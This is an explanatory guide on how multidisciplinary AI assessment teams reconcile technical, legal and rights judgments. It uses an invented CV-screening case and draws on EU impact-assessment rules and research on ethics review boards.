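# How AI assessment teams settle disagreements between technical and legal judgments

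## What the team has to decide, and why its members judge differently

Before using or releasing an AI system, organisations often ask a mixed group to judge whether it is acceptable. The group usually includes engineers who have tested the system, lawyers who know the rules that apply to it, and specialists in human rights or ethics who study its effects on people. The practice borrows from older ones, such as the environmental studies that many countries require before large building projects and the committees that review medical research. The group must reach one overall verdict: accept the system, accept it with conditions, send it back for more work, or reject it. A decision owner, which may be a manager, a board or a public authority, can then act on the verdict or against it.

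The members of such a group often disagree, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake, but often because they are answering different questions. An invented case illustrates this.

A logistics company in the European Union wants to buy a tool that screens CVs. The tool compares each CV with those of people the company's recruiters picked in the past, then sorts applicants into a shortlist and a reject pile. Recruiters interview from the shortlist, and nobody normally opens the reject pile. The engineer on the assessment team ran the tool on 1,000 old applications that recruiters had sorted by hand. Its results matched theirs for 92% of the applications, above the company's pass mark of 90%.

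The lawyer doubts that the company can legally use the tool at all. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and it is unclear whether a recruiter who sees only the shortlist has decided anything about the other applicants. The tool also marks people down for gaps in employment, which women have more often than men, so it may be discriminatory. The rights specialist thinks it is unfair that applicants who took two years off to care for a child lose their chance of an interview, never learn why, and cannot ask for a review. The specialist would still think so if the lawyer concluded that the tool was legal.

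### What "92% accurate" means

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. It is the figure most people outside engineering ask for, and it leaves out a good deal. The engineer's full results look like this:

| | Tool shortlists | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters judged suitable | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Recruiters judged unsuitable | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

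Engineers call a case "positive" when the system picks it out, which here means that the tool shortlists the applicant. A false positive is a case that the system picks out wrongly, and there are 30 of them: people on the shortlist whom the recruiters had judged unsuitable. The 50 suitable people in the reject pile are false negatives. Three further measures come from the same table:

- Precision is the share of the system's positives that are correct: 150 out of 180, or 83%.
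- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the system finds: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the system correctly leaves out: 770 out of 800, or 96%.

Most of the 92% comes from the large number of unsuitable applicants, who are easy to reject. A tool that rejected everybody would score 80% on this test. A suitable applicant has more reason to care about sensitivity, because the tool rejects one suitable applicant in four. The average also doesn't show how sensitivity differs between groups. Suppose 40 of the 200 suitable applicants had a career break of more than a year, and the tool shortlisted 18 of them (45%) but 132 of the other 160 (about 83%).

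In all of these numbers, "suitable" means only that a recruiter once thought so. If recruiters used to undervalue people with career breaks, the test counts the tool as correct when it does the same. The term "false positive" can also mislead colleagues. In fraud detection, a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion, so a lawyer who has worked on such systems may assume that a low false positive rate protects people. In the CV case, a false positive is an applicant who benefits from the error, and the people harmed are the false negatives.

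### Three kinds of judgment

The engineer has made a technical judgment, a finding about how a system behaves or performs. It rests on tests and is usually a matter of degree. The lawyer is trying to make a legal judgment, a finding about whether the law permits or requires a use. The answer is yes or no, even when the lawyer is unsure. The rights specialist has made a rights judgment, a finding about whether the organisation can justify to people an effect on their rights.

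Legal and rights judgments overlap more than these definitions suggest. Fundamental rights are law in the EU, and courts use a proportionality test to decide whether an interference with a right is justified. A lawyer and a rights specialist may therefore work from the same text. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an expert note for EU-funded researchers, separates rights from ethics by distinguishing two ways in which an AI system can be acceptable. It can fit the ethical values of the groups among whom it operates, and it can respect the rights and freedoms of the individuals it affects. For example, a screening tool might fit a workforce's values but still violate the rights of a few applicants.

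Keeping the legal and rights judgments separate is still useful, because finding that a system is lawful often leaves the rights question open. The law sets a minimum, its application to AI is unsettled in places, and an organisation can comply with it while doing things that would be hard to defend to the people affected. Some existing forms make a similar separation. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, has separate headings for the description and analysis of the AI system, lawfulness, risks to people, and necessity and proportionality.

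The three judgments rest on different evidence. An engineer relies on test results that another engineer could reproduce from the same data. A lawyer relies on statutes, court rulings and regulators' guidance, together with facts about how the company will use the tool, such as whether anyone reviews the rejected applications. A rights specialist needs to know who the affected people are, what they lose, what they say about it, and whether the company could have achieved the same goal with less harm. Running the tool on another 10,000 applications would sharpen the engineer's estimate but do almost nothing to help a lawyer who is unsure what counts as a human decision.

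These judgments also differ in whether the answer comes in degrees. Accuracy can be 92% or 93%, and the engineer can attach a margin of error. Lawfulness has no such scale, so a lawyer who is 70% confident that a tool is lawful does not mean that it is 70% lawful. Mixed teams can easily treat the lawyer's figure as comparable to the engineer's because both are percentages. Rights judgments fall in between, because an effect on a person can be mild or severe, but the specialist must eventually say whether the justification for it is good enough.

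It is harder to say who has the authority to give the answer. An engineer's authority comes from the method, because anyone competent who has access to the system can check a technical finding. Official standards to test against would help, but the EU has few. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems under the Act, and it concerns quality management. A company lawyer can only predict what a regulator or a court would say, and the prediction can be unreliable. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the British legal landscape for AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. No profession has final authority over a rights judgment. Courts settle the legal part, and on the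 rest the affected people have at least as good a claim to speak as the specialist who argues on their behalf.

Different mistakes harm different people in different ways. If the engineer overestimates the tool, the company interviews the wrong applicants and misses good ones, though with monitoring it can find the fault and perhaps repair it. If the lawyer wrongly clears the tool, the company may face fines, claims from applicants and an order to stop using it. If the lawyer wrongly blocks it, the company loses a useful and lawful tool, and the error is hard to spot because nobody sees the tool at work. If the rights specialist wrongly accepts the tool, the harm falls on applicants, who are not on the team and may never find out what happened to them.

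So "the model is 92% accurate" and "the use is unlawful" can both be true. The accuracy figure measures how often the tool's output matches the recruiters' old decisions, while the legal judgment concerns the conditions under which the company may let that output settle someone's application. If the legal problem is that no human takes part in the rejection, raising accuracy to 99% doesn't fix it. The lawyer doesn't dispute the 92%, so an engineer who repeats the test result hasn't answered the objection. Nor is a legal doubt a reason for the lawyer to distrust the tests.

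But the judgments inform one another. The gap between 45% and 83% is a technical finding that a lawyer needs when asking whether the tool discriminates, and the rights specialist can use it to see who is disadvantaged. It does not decide either question, since someone still has to judge how large a gap the law allows and whether the company has a good enough reason for it.

### Where such teams work

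These mixed teams work mainly in three settings, and their power differs in each. The most common is the impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people, done before the system is used. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they put an automated decision system into service. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department must add. The department and its senior officials remain responsible for the decision to go ahead. The assessment does not apply to private employers such as the logistics company.

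According to Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* (2026), Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 required "controllers" to carry out a data protection impact assessment when their processing is likely to create a high risk for individuals. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the company, even though somebody else built the tool. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, opened a consultation on a common template. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* (2026), the form records the advice of the data protection officer and, where appropriate, the views of the people concerned. It ends with a formal decision to approve, approve conditionally, reject, or refer the matter to the regulator.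 The controller makes this decision, with the officer only advising, but must consult the regulator first if the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is still high.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is newer and narrower. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text of Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires the assessment from only some "deployers", the organisations that use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm note, includes recruitment among the Act's high-risk uses. An ordinary private employer still falls outside Article 27, but a city council that bought the same CV tool would have to do the assessment.

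The council would describe how and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and how people will oversee the tool. It would also have to say what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The rights specialist finds something close to this missing from the company's plan. The council would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 contains no approval step, so the decision stays with the council. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

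This duty now starts on 2 December 2027, not in August 2026 as older guides say. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July 2026, postponed the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including Article 27. The regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025. For systems on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the rules generally apply only after a significant change in design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

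The official template is not yet final. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission confirms the December 2027 date and invites comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Public authorities that want to start sooner can follow the five phases in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

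Ethics review boards are the second setting, and those that review research often do make the decision. In the United States, an institutional review board can approve a study on human subjects, demand changes or refuse it, and the university's management cannot approve a study that the board has refused. But the board's remit is narrow. Under federal rules, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, and those may be the main worry for an AI project. In Europe, projects that seek EU research money go through an ethics review. Mantelero observes that the traditional form of this review does not focus specifically on fundamental rights, and offers a method for adding them in a note that is expert advice without official force. Mantelero also warns that reviewers may well assess very similar projects differently. Boards that companies or police forces set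 up to discuss their own AI systems usually only advise.

The third setting is the safety committee of a company that builds AI models. The committee typically reviews a model before release, when it has thousands of possible uses and nobody can list them all, so the evidence tends to be technical, such as tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Most of these committees recommend, and an executive or the board decides. In the EU, developers of the most capable models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the code that requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works.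 The code also covers resources and risk culture, but the report concentrates on the division of responsibility, which it finds most in need of clarification.

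## Setting up the team and running its meetings

The CV-screening team has one engineer, one lawyer and one rights specialist because the example needed one of each. A real organisation has to choose its team, and the choice affects which objections the team raises. Much of the best evidence on how such groups behave comes from committees that review medical research. Researchers have recorded the committees' meetings, interviewed members and given several committees the same application to see whether they agree. Protecting study participants is a narrower job than judging an AI system, but these committees also mix technical experts with members chosen for other reasons.

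### Members and advisers

A member takes part in the whole discussion and shares responsibility for the verdict, while an adviser only answers questions. The main argument for making someone a member is that an adviser hears only the questions members think to ask. If the logistics company's team emails a lawyer to ask whether the tool complies with data protection law, the lawyer may never learn that the tool marks people down for career gaps, so the team may overlook discrimination law. A recruiter is worth having as a member for a similar reason, since recruiters know whether anyone ever looks at the rejected applications.

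Large teams are slow, and some people with useful knowledge have a stake in the answer. The tool's vendor knows it better than anyone at the company but wants the sale, so the vendor's engineers should answer questions and leave before the team decides. Specialists in narrow subjects, such as disability law, can advise on the few cases that need them. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies and found that outside experts helped when boards used them, though researchers know little about how often that happens.

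Extra members don't necessarily contribute much. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings of institutional review boards at eight of the top 25 US academic medical centres. Most of the substance came from the chair and the primary reviewers, who had studied the application in advance. US rules require only five members, while some surveys put the average at 15 or more, and the researchers suggested that smaller boards could work equally well. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because a member who is silent at most meetings may still speak up when an application needs it. But the study does suggest that a lawyer who attends without a specific question to answer will probably say little.

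A meeting's subject also seems to affect how much each member speaks. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* counted the words that voting members spoke at 49 meetings of panels that advise the US medicines regulator. Compared with physicians, biostatisticians spoke about 373 more words and other non-physicians spoke about 213 fewer. One plausible reason is that the panels met largely to discuss trial data, which is the statisticians' subject. If an AI team spends its meeting going through test results, the engineers will do most of the talking, so the legal and rights questions need their own agenda items.

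There is very little research on how lawyers fare in these groups. None of the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed discussed legal expertise. A conference poster by Lidz, Candilis and colleagues (2009), *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making*, quotes an attorney on a review board who described the job as that of "a lay person" who checks whether the consent form explains the risks fairly. Another member thought that lawyers, like nurses and pharmacists, should be secondary reviewers. These are two remarks from a large set of interviews. An AI team that treated its lawyer this way would waste one of the people it most needs, because it has to decide, among other things, whether the use is lawful.

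### Whom the lawyer speaks for

The company's lawyer advises on what could go wrong for the company, while the rest of the team wants to know what the law allows. These questions can have different answers. For example, rejected applicants rarely find out how a company handled their applications, so few will complain about a screening tool, and the chance of a fine may be low even if the tool is unlawful. A lawyer who tells the team that the legal risk is small may be right, but an engineer could easily take this to mean that the use is legal.

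In *Beyond silos*, Siclari, Lannier and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches to compliance that match these two questions. They were working on RegCheck, a University of Luxembourg project in which lawyers and software engineers are developing a tool to check whether financial apps comply with EU data protection law. In a formal approach, the lawyer looks for gaps between what an organisation does and what the rules require, and ranks each gap by the authority of the rule, so breaking a statute counts for more than departing from a regulator's guidance. In a risk-based approach, the lawyer also considers the context, the regulator's priorities and the likely penalty.

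The RegCheck team chose the formal approach. It accepted that a company board deciding how much to spend on compliance may care more about financial risk, but warned that building such considerations into an assessment can pre-empt judgments that the people receiving it should make.

There is a reasonable case for letting the lawyer speak for the organisation, because the decision owner needs to know about fines and lawsuits, and an in-house lawyer often knows the business well enough to suggest a change that would make a doubtful use lawful. But a lawyer in that role may find it awkward to write that a project the managers want is illegal, and then nobody on the team makes the legal argument for the people the law protects.

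The simplest arrangement is to ask two questions separately. The first is whether the use is lawful on the lawyer's best reading of the law, and the team takes the answer as its legal judgment. The second is what the company could lose if that reading is wrong, which is a matter for the decision owner. When the stakes are high, an outside lawyer can answer the first question, although the company still pays that lawyer.

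### Whether affected people are members

An applicant on the team would know things that the rights specialist doesn't. Someone who has lost interviews after a career break, for example, would know how people explain a gap on a CV and what they do after a rejection that gives no reason. Being on the team also gives affected people some say in a decision about what others may do to them. But one or two people can't represent thousands of applicants, and the company may be unwilling to show them a vendor's confidential documents. A lone outsider may also lend approval to a decision that they had no real power to change.

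Medical review boards have decades of experience working with members from outside the institution. For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings attended by these community members and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Boards seldom made community members primary reviewers, and the community members were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in those roles. They played a much larger role when they had no application assigned to them, and then they often talked about what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientific view more than they represented a community.

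Giving members something to review may help experts contribute, but giving a lay person a technical file seems to make it harder for them to contribute.

Other studies found the same interest in consent forms. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, a survey at the US National Institutes of Health, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who replied saw reviewing the consent document as their main duty. Yet consent was the topic boards were least likely to miss in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012). The boards discussed it in 102 of 104 reviews and covered other required topics less evenly. Lay members may be part of the reason consent came up so often. Still, an AI team could easily repeat the pattern by asking a former applicant to improve the wording of the privacy notice without ever asking whether the tool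 should count career gaps at all.

Lay members' experiences also depend on the board. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, an overview of such studies, nonscientists at the National Institutes of Health felt that other members listened to them, while those at academic health centres reported feeling ill prepared and not respected.

A separate panel of affected people may work better than a single seat on the team. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study that compared nonscientist members of review boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers from outside the review board. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities. The logistics company could ask a panel of past applicants, some with career breaks, to examine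 the tool and report to the team. The team can ignore a report more easily than a person in the room, so a panel member should present it and stay for the discussion. An organisation can go further and put its projects before an outside committee, as West Midlands Police in England does.

### Who chairs

The chair decides what the team discusses and when to end the discussion, and on the boards that Candilis and colleagues studied, the chair was also one of the people who spoke most. If the manager in charge of the recruitment project chairs, they could get answers quickly and would know what changes are feasible, but they probably want the tool approved. A lawyer may let the meeting end once the legal question is settled, and an engineer may do the same once the test results are settled. A chair from another part of the organisation has less reason to favour an outcome, but may not notice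 when someone avoids a technical question.

Rank also matters. *From anonymity to “open doors”*, an interview study of review boards, describes a scientist, new to the board, who was appalled by a colleague's poorly planned study but unwilling to approach him about it outside the meeting. Many boards keep reviewers anonymous for this reason. A company team of four can't keep its members anonymous, so it is more important that the chair does not manage the other members or decide their promotions.

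A good chair also notices who has not spoken. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* warns that a few members often dominate board discussions because of their authority, expertise or personality, and that an attendance list does not show whether the others had a say. It recommends reviewing minutes or recordings, or regularly asking members whether they feel heard. On the US medical device panels, women spoke about 187 fewer words than men after the researchers adjusted for profession, a difference a chair could easily miss without counting.

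For a company team, the safest choice is probably someone from outside the project who is not responsible for any of the three judgments. This is an inference from how people behave in meetings. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which combination of members and training makes a board most effective.

### How far committees differ on the same case

If membership matters as much as this suggests, committees should reach different verdicts on the same case, and they often do. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) examined 18 applications that three research ethics committees in one part of the UK had each reviewed independently. The committees' decisions differed on seven of them.

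The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when committees agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. The best estimate is therefore fairly weak agreement, but 18 applications were too few to say much more. ARDC's *Same Data, Different Decisions* describes a more recent Australian exercise in which 18 ethics review bodies judged one application, with very different approaches and outcomes.

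Committees might differ because they follow different procedures, but individual experts also disagree a great deal. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers from Stanford University and iGEM, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology, studied reviews of "dual-use" research, which somebody could misuse to cause harm. They gave 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students short descriptions of four real projects from the competition. Between 8 and 11 of the experts assessed each project by answering questions about its possible harms and benefits, rating its overall risk from 1 to 5, and saying which of eight measures they would recommend, from more training to stopping the project.

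On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings spanned four of the five levels. The researchers found no evidence that the experts varied less than the students. On average, pairs of experts who had assessed the same project agreed on only 60% of the eight measures.

The researchers then calculated how likely a committee is to have no member who thinks a project should stop. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project called "Insect vectors" thought its team should stop, or at least seriously consider it. If a quarter of all experts hold this view and an institution picks five reviewers at random, the chance that none of the five holds it is (6/8)⁵, or 23.7%. For a project on psilocybin, where one expert in eight favoured stopping, the chance is (7/8)⁵, or 51.3%. Discussion may not help such a committee, because groups that start out in agreement tend to become surer of themselves.

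These figures are rough because they come from only eight people. The reviewers also worked alone and could not question the project's team or one another, so the researchers expect real groups to vary less. The researchers had also chosen projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. Different AI teams will probably reach the same verdict on a spam filter, but their verdicts can differ on less obvious cases like the CV tool.

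When a verdict depends on who is on the team, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only mean that nobody on the team held the opposite view. Applicants to two companies could also get different protection from the same tool. Researchers who study dual-use research make a similar point about the public, who bear the risks of research whichever institution reviews it. If institutions tolerate different levels of risk, they can't all match the level the public would accept.

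On the same assumptions, a committee of ten would have no member in favour of stopping 6% of the time for "Insect vectors" and 26% of the time for the psilocybin project. But the extra members may just stay silent. Choosing members who are known to see such cases differently can help more. For its most serious decisions, an organisation can also ask a second team to assess the same system without seeing the first team's verdict. If the two teams disagree, the decision owner learns that the case is close, though not which team is right.

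### Written opinions before discussion

An easier precaution is to have members write down their views before they meet. The dual-use researchers recommend that members think in private, then each share their initial thoughts in full before any discussion. This gives the group more information, keeps it from fixating on the first idea anyone mentions, and makes it harder for confident or senior members to dominate. If the CV team's engineer opens the meeting with "92% accurate", the rights specialist may spend the next half hour asking about accuracy and not raise the career breaks.

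Writing opinions first takes time, and people may defend a view more stubbornly once they have put their name to it. If the facts are unclear, they may also write about different things, and several of the dual-use reviewers said they had too little information. A form is also unlikely to change minds by itself. The students in that study rated each project before and after working through the questions on harms and benefits, and on average their ratings hardly changed. The benefit comes mainly from what team members learn by reading each other's opinions. A team can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a factual description of the system before anyone writes, and by making it normal for people to change their minds at the meeting.

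*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of this procedure, used to assess a research tool from Seoul National University. The tool explains a person's polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes, an estimate of inherited risk that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The assessors split into three groups: one for ethics, law and human rights, one for healthcare, and one for AI technology. The groups worked separately at first, to avoid bias and make full use of their own expertise. They then exchanged draft reports and took the comments into account in their final versions.

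As part of their method, the assessors examined claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as that the tool helps doctors explain genetic risk to patients. The evidence is whatever bears on the claim, including documents, code, designs and test results. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The assessors treated the developers' statements about their system as claims to check.

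In the diabetes case, the tool could break a patient's score down into the contributions of particular genes. The assessors asked whether this would help a doctor in a consultation, but nobody had tested the tool in practice or collected feedback from users. They therefore had evidence of what the software displays, but not that it improves conversations with patients. The technical group also judged that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use.

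The same method works on the CV tool. The step from the 92% match to the claim that the tool picks out suitable applicants relies on the recruiters' old decisions. When the team writes down that step, the rights specialist can challenge it and still accept the engineer's figure, and the engineer can see what the specialist is disputing.

The diabetes groups first wrote up their concerns in their own words, then sorted them under the four principles and seven requirements in the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. This gave everyone a shared vocabulary, but the headings are broad. A breach of data protection law and a weakness in data quality could both appear under "privacy and data governance", although only the first makes using the system unlawful. A team that borrows the method should keep each concern's original wording next to its heading.

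The assessors also expected members to argue their views as contributions to a joint effort, without trying to win. The paper describes one team's work and does not compare its results with those of a team using another method. Two members of the healthcare group came from the graduate school that built the tool, so the assessment was not fully independent. The assessment was also meant to improve an early design, and a team with the power to reject a system might find it harder to cooperate as well.

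### What RegCheck's lawyers and engineers learned

Separate work only helps if members can understand one another's opinions afterwards. RegCheck's six experts had to turn legal duties into software requirements, and they found that lawyers and engineers used some ordinary words differently. For example, the lawyers called a rule "incomplete" if they could not specify it until they knew the country and the circumstances, while the engineers used the word for a requirement with information missing, such as a time limit.

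EU data protection law requires organisations to answer people's requests about their data "without undue delay". Lawmakers left the phrase open on purpose, but programmers need a specific time limit. The team decided that the system must acknowledge a request and then, within one month, send the data, explain the delay, or explain why it will not act and how the person can complain. An AI assessment team has the same difficulty with words such as "necessary", "fair" and "significant". Spending ten minutes discussing what each member means by them is likely to save time later.

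One of the six was a specialist in legal informatics, the study of how computers can represent and process legal rules, and had more than five years of experience in projects that combined law and software engineering. Siclari and colleagues call this person crucial to the final stage, when the team had to keep the requirements both legally sound and possible to program. Most companies have nobody like this, but a lawyer who has worked on several software projects or an engineer who has handled regulatory audits could fill the role. A team that relies on only one such person will have a problem when that person is wrong or away.

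The group also concluded that not everyone needs to take part in every stage. For example, the lawyers could analyse the legal sources alone, but choosing which parts of the law to cover was a joint task. The team had not planned this division, and the lawyers and engineers went back and forth a good deal. They later thought this had taken extra time but had helped them understand one another. They advise other teams to agree on concepts and roles in joint workshops, and to draft a few examples together before dividing the work. This advice comes from one research team, which was building a tool and had no deadline for approving a product. An assessment team could do the equivalent by working through one old case together before taking on a live one.

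### How Stanford's panel works with researchers

The people who built a system also have to answer the team's objections, and it helps if they have a reason to reply. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review gives grant applicants one by making the exchange a condition of funding. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it assessed 41 proposals for grants from the university's AI institute.

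Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will reduce those risks. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reviews them. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from its general field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score it from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The chairs use the scores, which the researchers never see, to choose which proposals the whole panel should discuss.

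All researchers then receive the written comments without the reviewers' names, and some have to reply. The chairs pass the replies to the panelists and send back a response, so panelists don't have to argue directly with colleagues. This continues until the panel is ready to make its recommendation. The institute makes the final decision, but it does not release the money before the panel reaches that point.

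The panel asked for a reply on all six large proposals and on 10 of the 35 small ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41. Researchers developing a way to detect stress at work had written only that they would take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. After meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this promise, although it would do little to stop an employer from misusing a later product.

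Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 projects responded. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Of the six respondents whom the panel had asked for a reply, four said the process had influenced their design. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a specific change they had made. Some wanted more help than they got. One medical researcher said that "the hard stuff is figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is".

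The survey has clear limits. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, a third of the projects did not respond, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also asked researchers what they thought of the process but did not measure whether their projects did less harm. Still, the panel added to what applicants had written. It raised new ethical issues on 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 that it passed without asking for a reply.

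The review has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that it had covered more than 160 proposals and 250 researchers. Stanford HAI describes the panelists as coaches. If the available safeguards are not enough for the level of risk, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and informs the funder.

A company could copy much of this by holding back a launch budget until the engineers have answered the team's written comments. But people who help design a safeguard through coaching will find it harder to say later that it isn't good enough. The Stanford panelists were not always comfortable as coaches, and in the first year they tended to act as reviewers. They disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection and about whether a flaw in a project's methods counts as an ethical problem. In sociology it can,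 because wrong results may mislead policymakers.

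## Finding out what the disagreement is about

The Stanford panelists disagreed about how much risk justifies rejecting a project and whether the panel should consider flawed methods. More time on a project's details could not have settled either question. Someone has to decide the first, and the people who set up the panel could settle the second with a line in its instructions. AI assessment teams can waste time in the same way, so it helps to identify the type of disagreement before trying to resolve it.

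### How to sort a disagreement

Most disagreements in a mixed team are about a fact, the meaning of a word, what the law requires, how much is enough, or who should answer the question. The chair can start by asking each side to restate its view without the disputed word. For example, "the tool is biased" might become "the tool rejects more women than men with the same experience". If the other side accepts the new sentence, the two sides were only using the word differently. This step comes first because nobody can test a claim or look it up without knowing what it means.

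If the disagreement continues, the chair asks each side what would change its mind. An answer like "a bigger test" suggests that the sides disagree about a fact, while "a court ruling" suggests that the law is unclear. Someone who accepts all the figures and the lawyer's advice but still objects probably disagrees about where to set the threshold. At any stage, a member may say that the matter is outside the team's remit, and the team then has to settle that question before it goes on.

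This is a rule of thumb, and one complaint often contains several disagreements. In the CV case, the claim that the tool is unfair to people who took career breaks can lead to all five:

| Kind of disagreement | Question from the CV case | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | Does the tool really miss more people with career breaks, or were there too few in the test to tell? | A calculation or another test |
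| One word, two meanings | Is the tool "biased"? | A shared definition, or two different words |
| Unclear law | Has a recruiter who sees only the shortlist decided anything about the other applicants? | A legal opinion, a regulator's answer or a court ruling |
| How much is enough | How large a gap between the groups is acceptable? | A decision by someone with authority |
| Whose question it is | May the team challenge the use of career breaks as a hiring criterion? | A clearer or wider remit |

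### Disputed facts

Suppose the recruitment manager says that the gap in shortlisting rates, 45% against 83%, proves nothing because the test included only 40 suitable applicants with long career breaks. The engineer can check this by calculating 95% confidence intervals for the true rates, which are about 30% to 60% for people with career breaks and about 76% to 88% for the others. The ranges don't overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

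Other factual disputes need new evidence. If the manager says that recruiters will look through the reject pile whenever the shortlist is thin, and the lawyer doubts it, the team could test this with a two-week trial that logs which files recruiters open. It is best to agree beforehand what result would prove each side wrong, because people tend to find faults in a test after it goes against them.

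If a team mistakes a disputed fact for a clash of values, it may vote or compromise on something it could have checked. The manager and the lawyer might agree to "encourage" recruiters to open rejected applications, and never find out whether recruiters open them. A team can also mistake a clash of values for a disputed fact, and order more tests when nobody disputes the results.

### One word with two meanings

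An engineer might say that a hiring tool isn't biased because it doesn't use an applicant's sex, while a lawyer might call it biased because it marks people down for career breaks, which women have more often. Under EU discrimination law, a neutral-looking criterion that puts women at a disadvantage can count as discrimination unless the employer can justify it. The engineer and the lawyer can both be describing the tool correctly but mean different things by "biased". Even two engineers may mean different things, because their field has several competing measures of fairness.

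A similar case appears in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It draws on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 11 were with providers, who develop AI systems, 10 with deployers, 5 with organisations that are both, and 12 with independent experts and others who knew the systems. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

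One of the systems assesses risks in prisoners' behaviour. A deployer said that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used, while an expert said that it seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both may be right, because checking a system's variables is different from comparing its results for different groups, though one of them may be wrong about the facts.

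"High risk" causes similar confusion. In everyday speech it means likely to cause serious harm, while in the AI Act it is a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. One of FRA's interviewees said their system was not high risk because safeguards had ruled out any risks. Another said theirs was not high risk because it did not process personal data. Neither reason comes from the Act's definition. Some people discussing the same system classified it differently, which FRA attributes to different readings of the Act and possibly to differences in what they knew about the Act and the system. A provider that wrongly puts its system outside the category may skip the safeguards the Act requires.

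The word "explainable" is harder still. A team of five, including a former appeals court judge, software engineers and AI researchers, studied its technical and legal meanings in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026). Their example was a system, still in development, that helps intensive care staff choose which patients can move to another ward when beds run short. It predicts, for instance, how much longer each patient will need intensive care.

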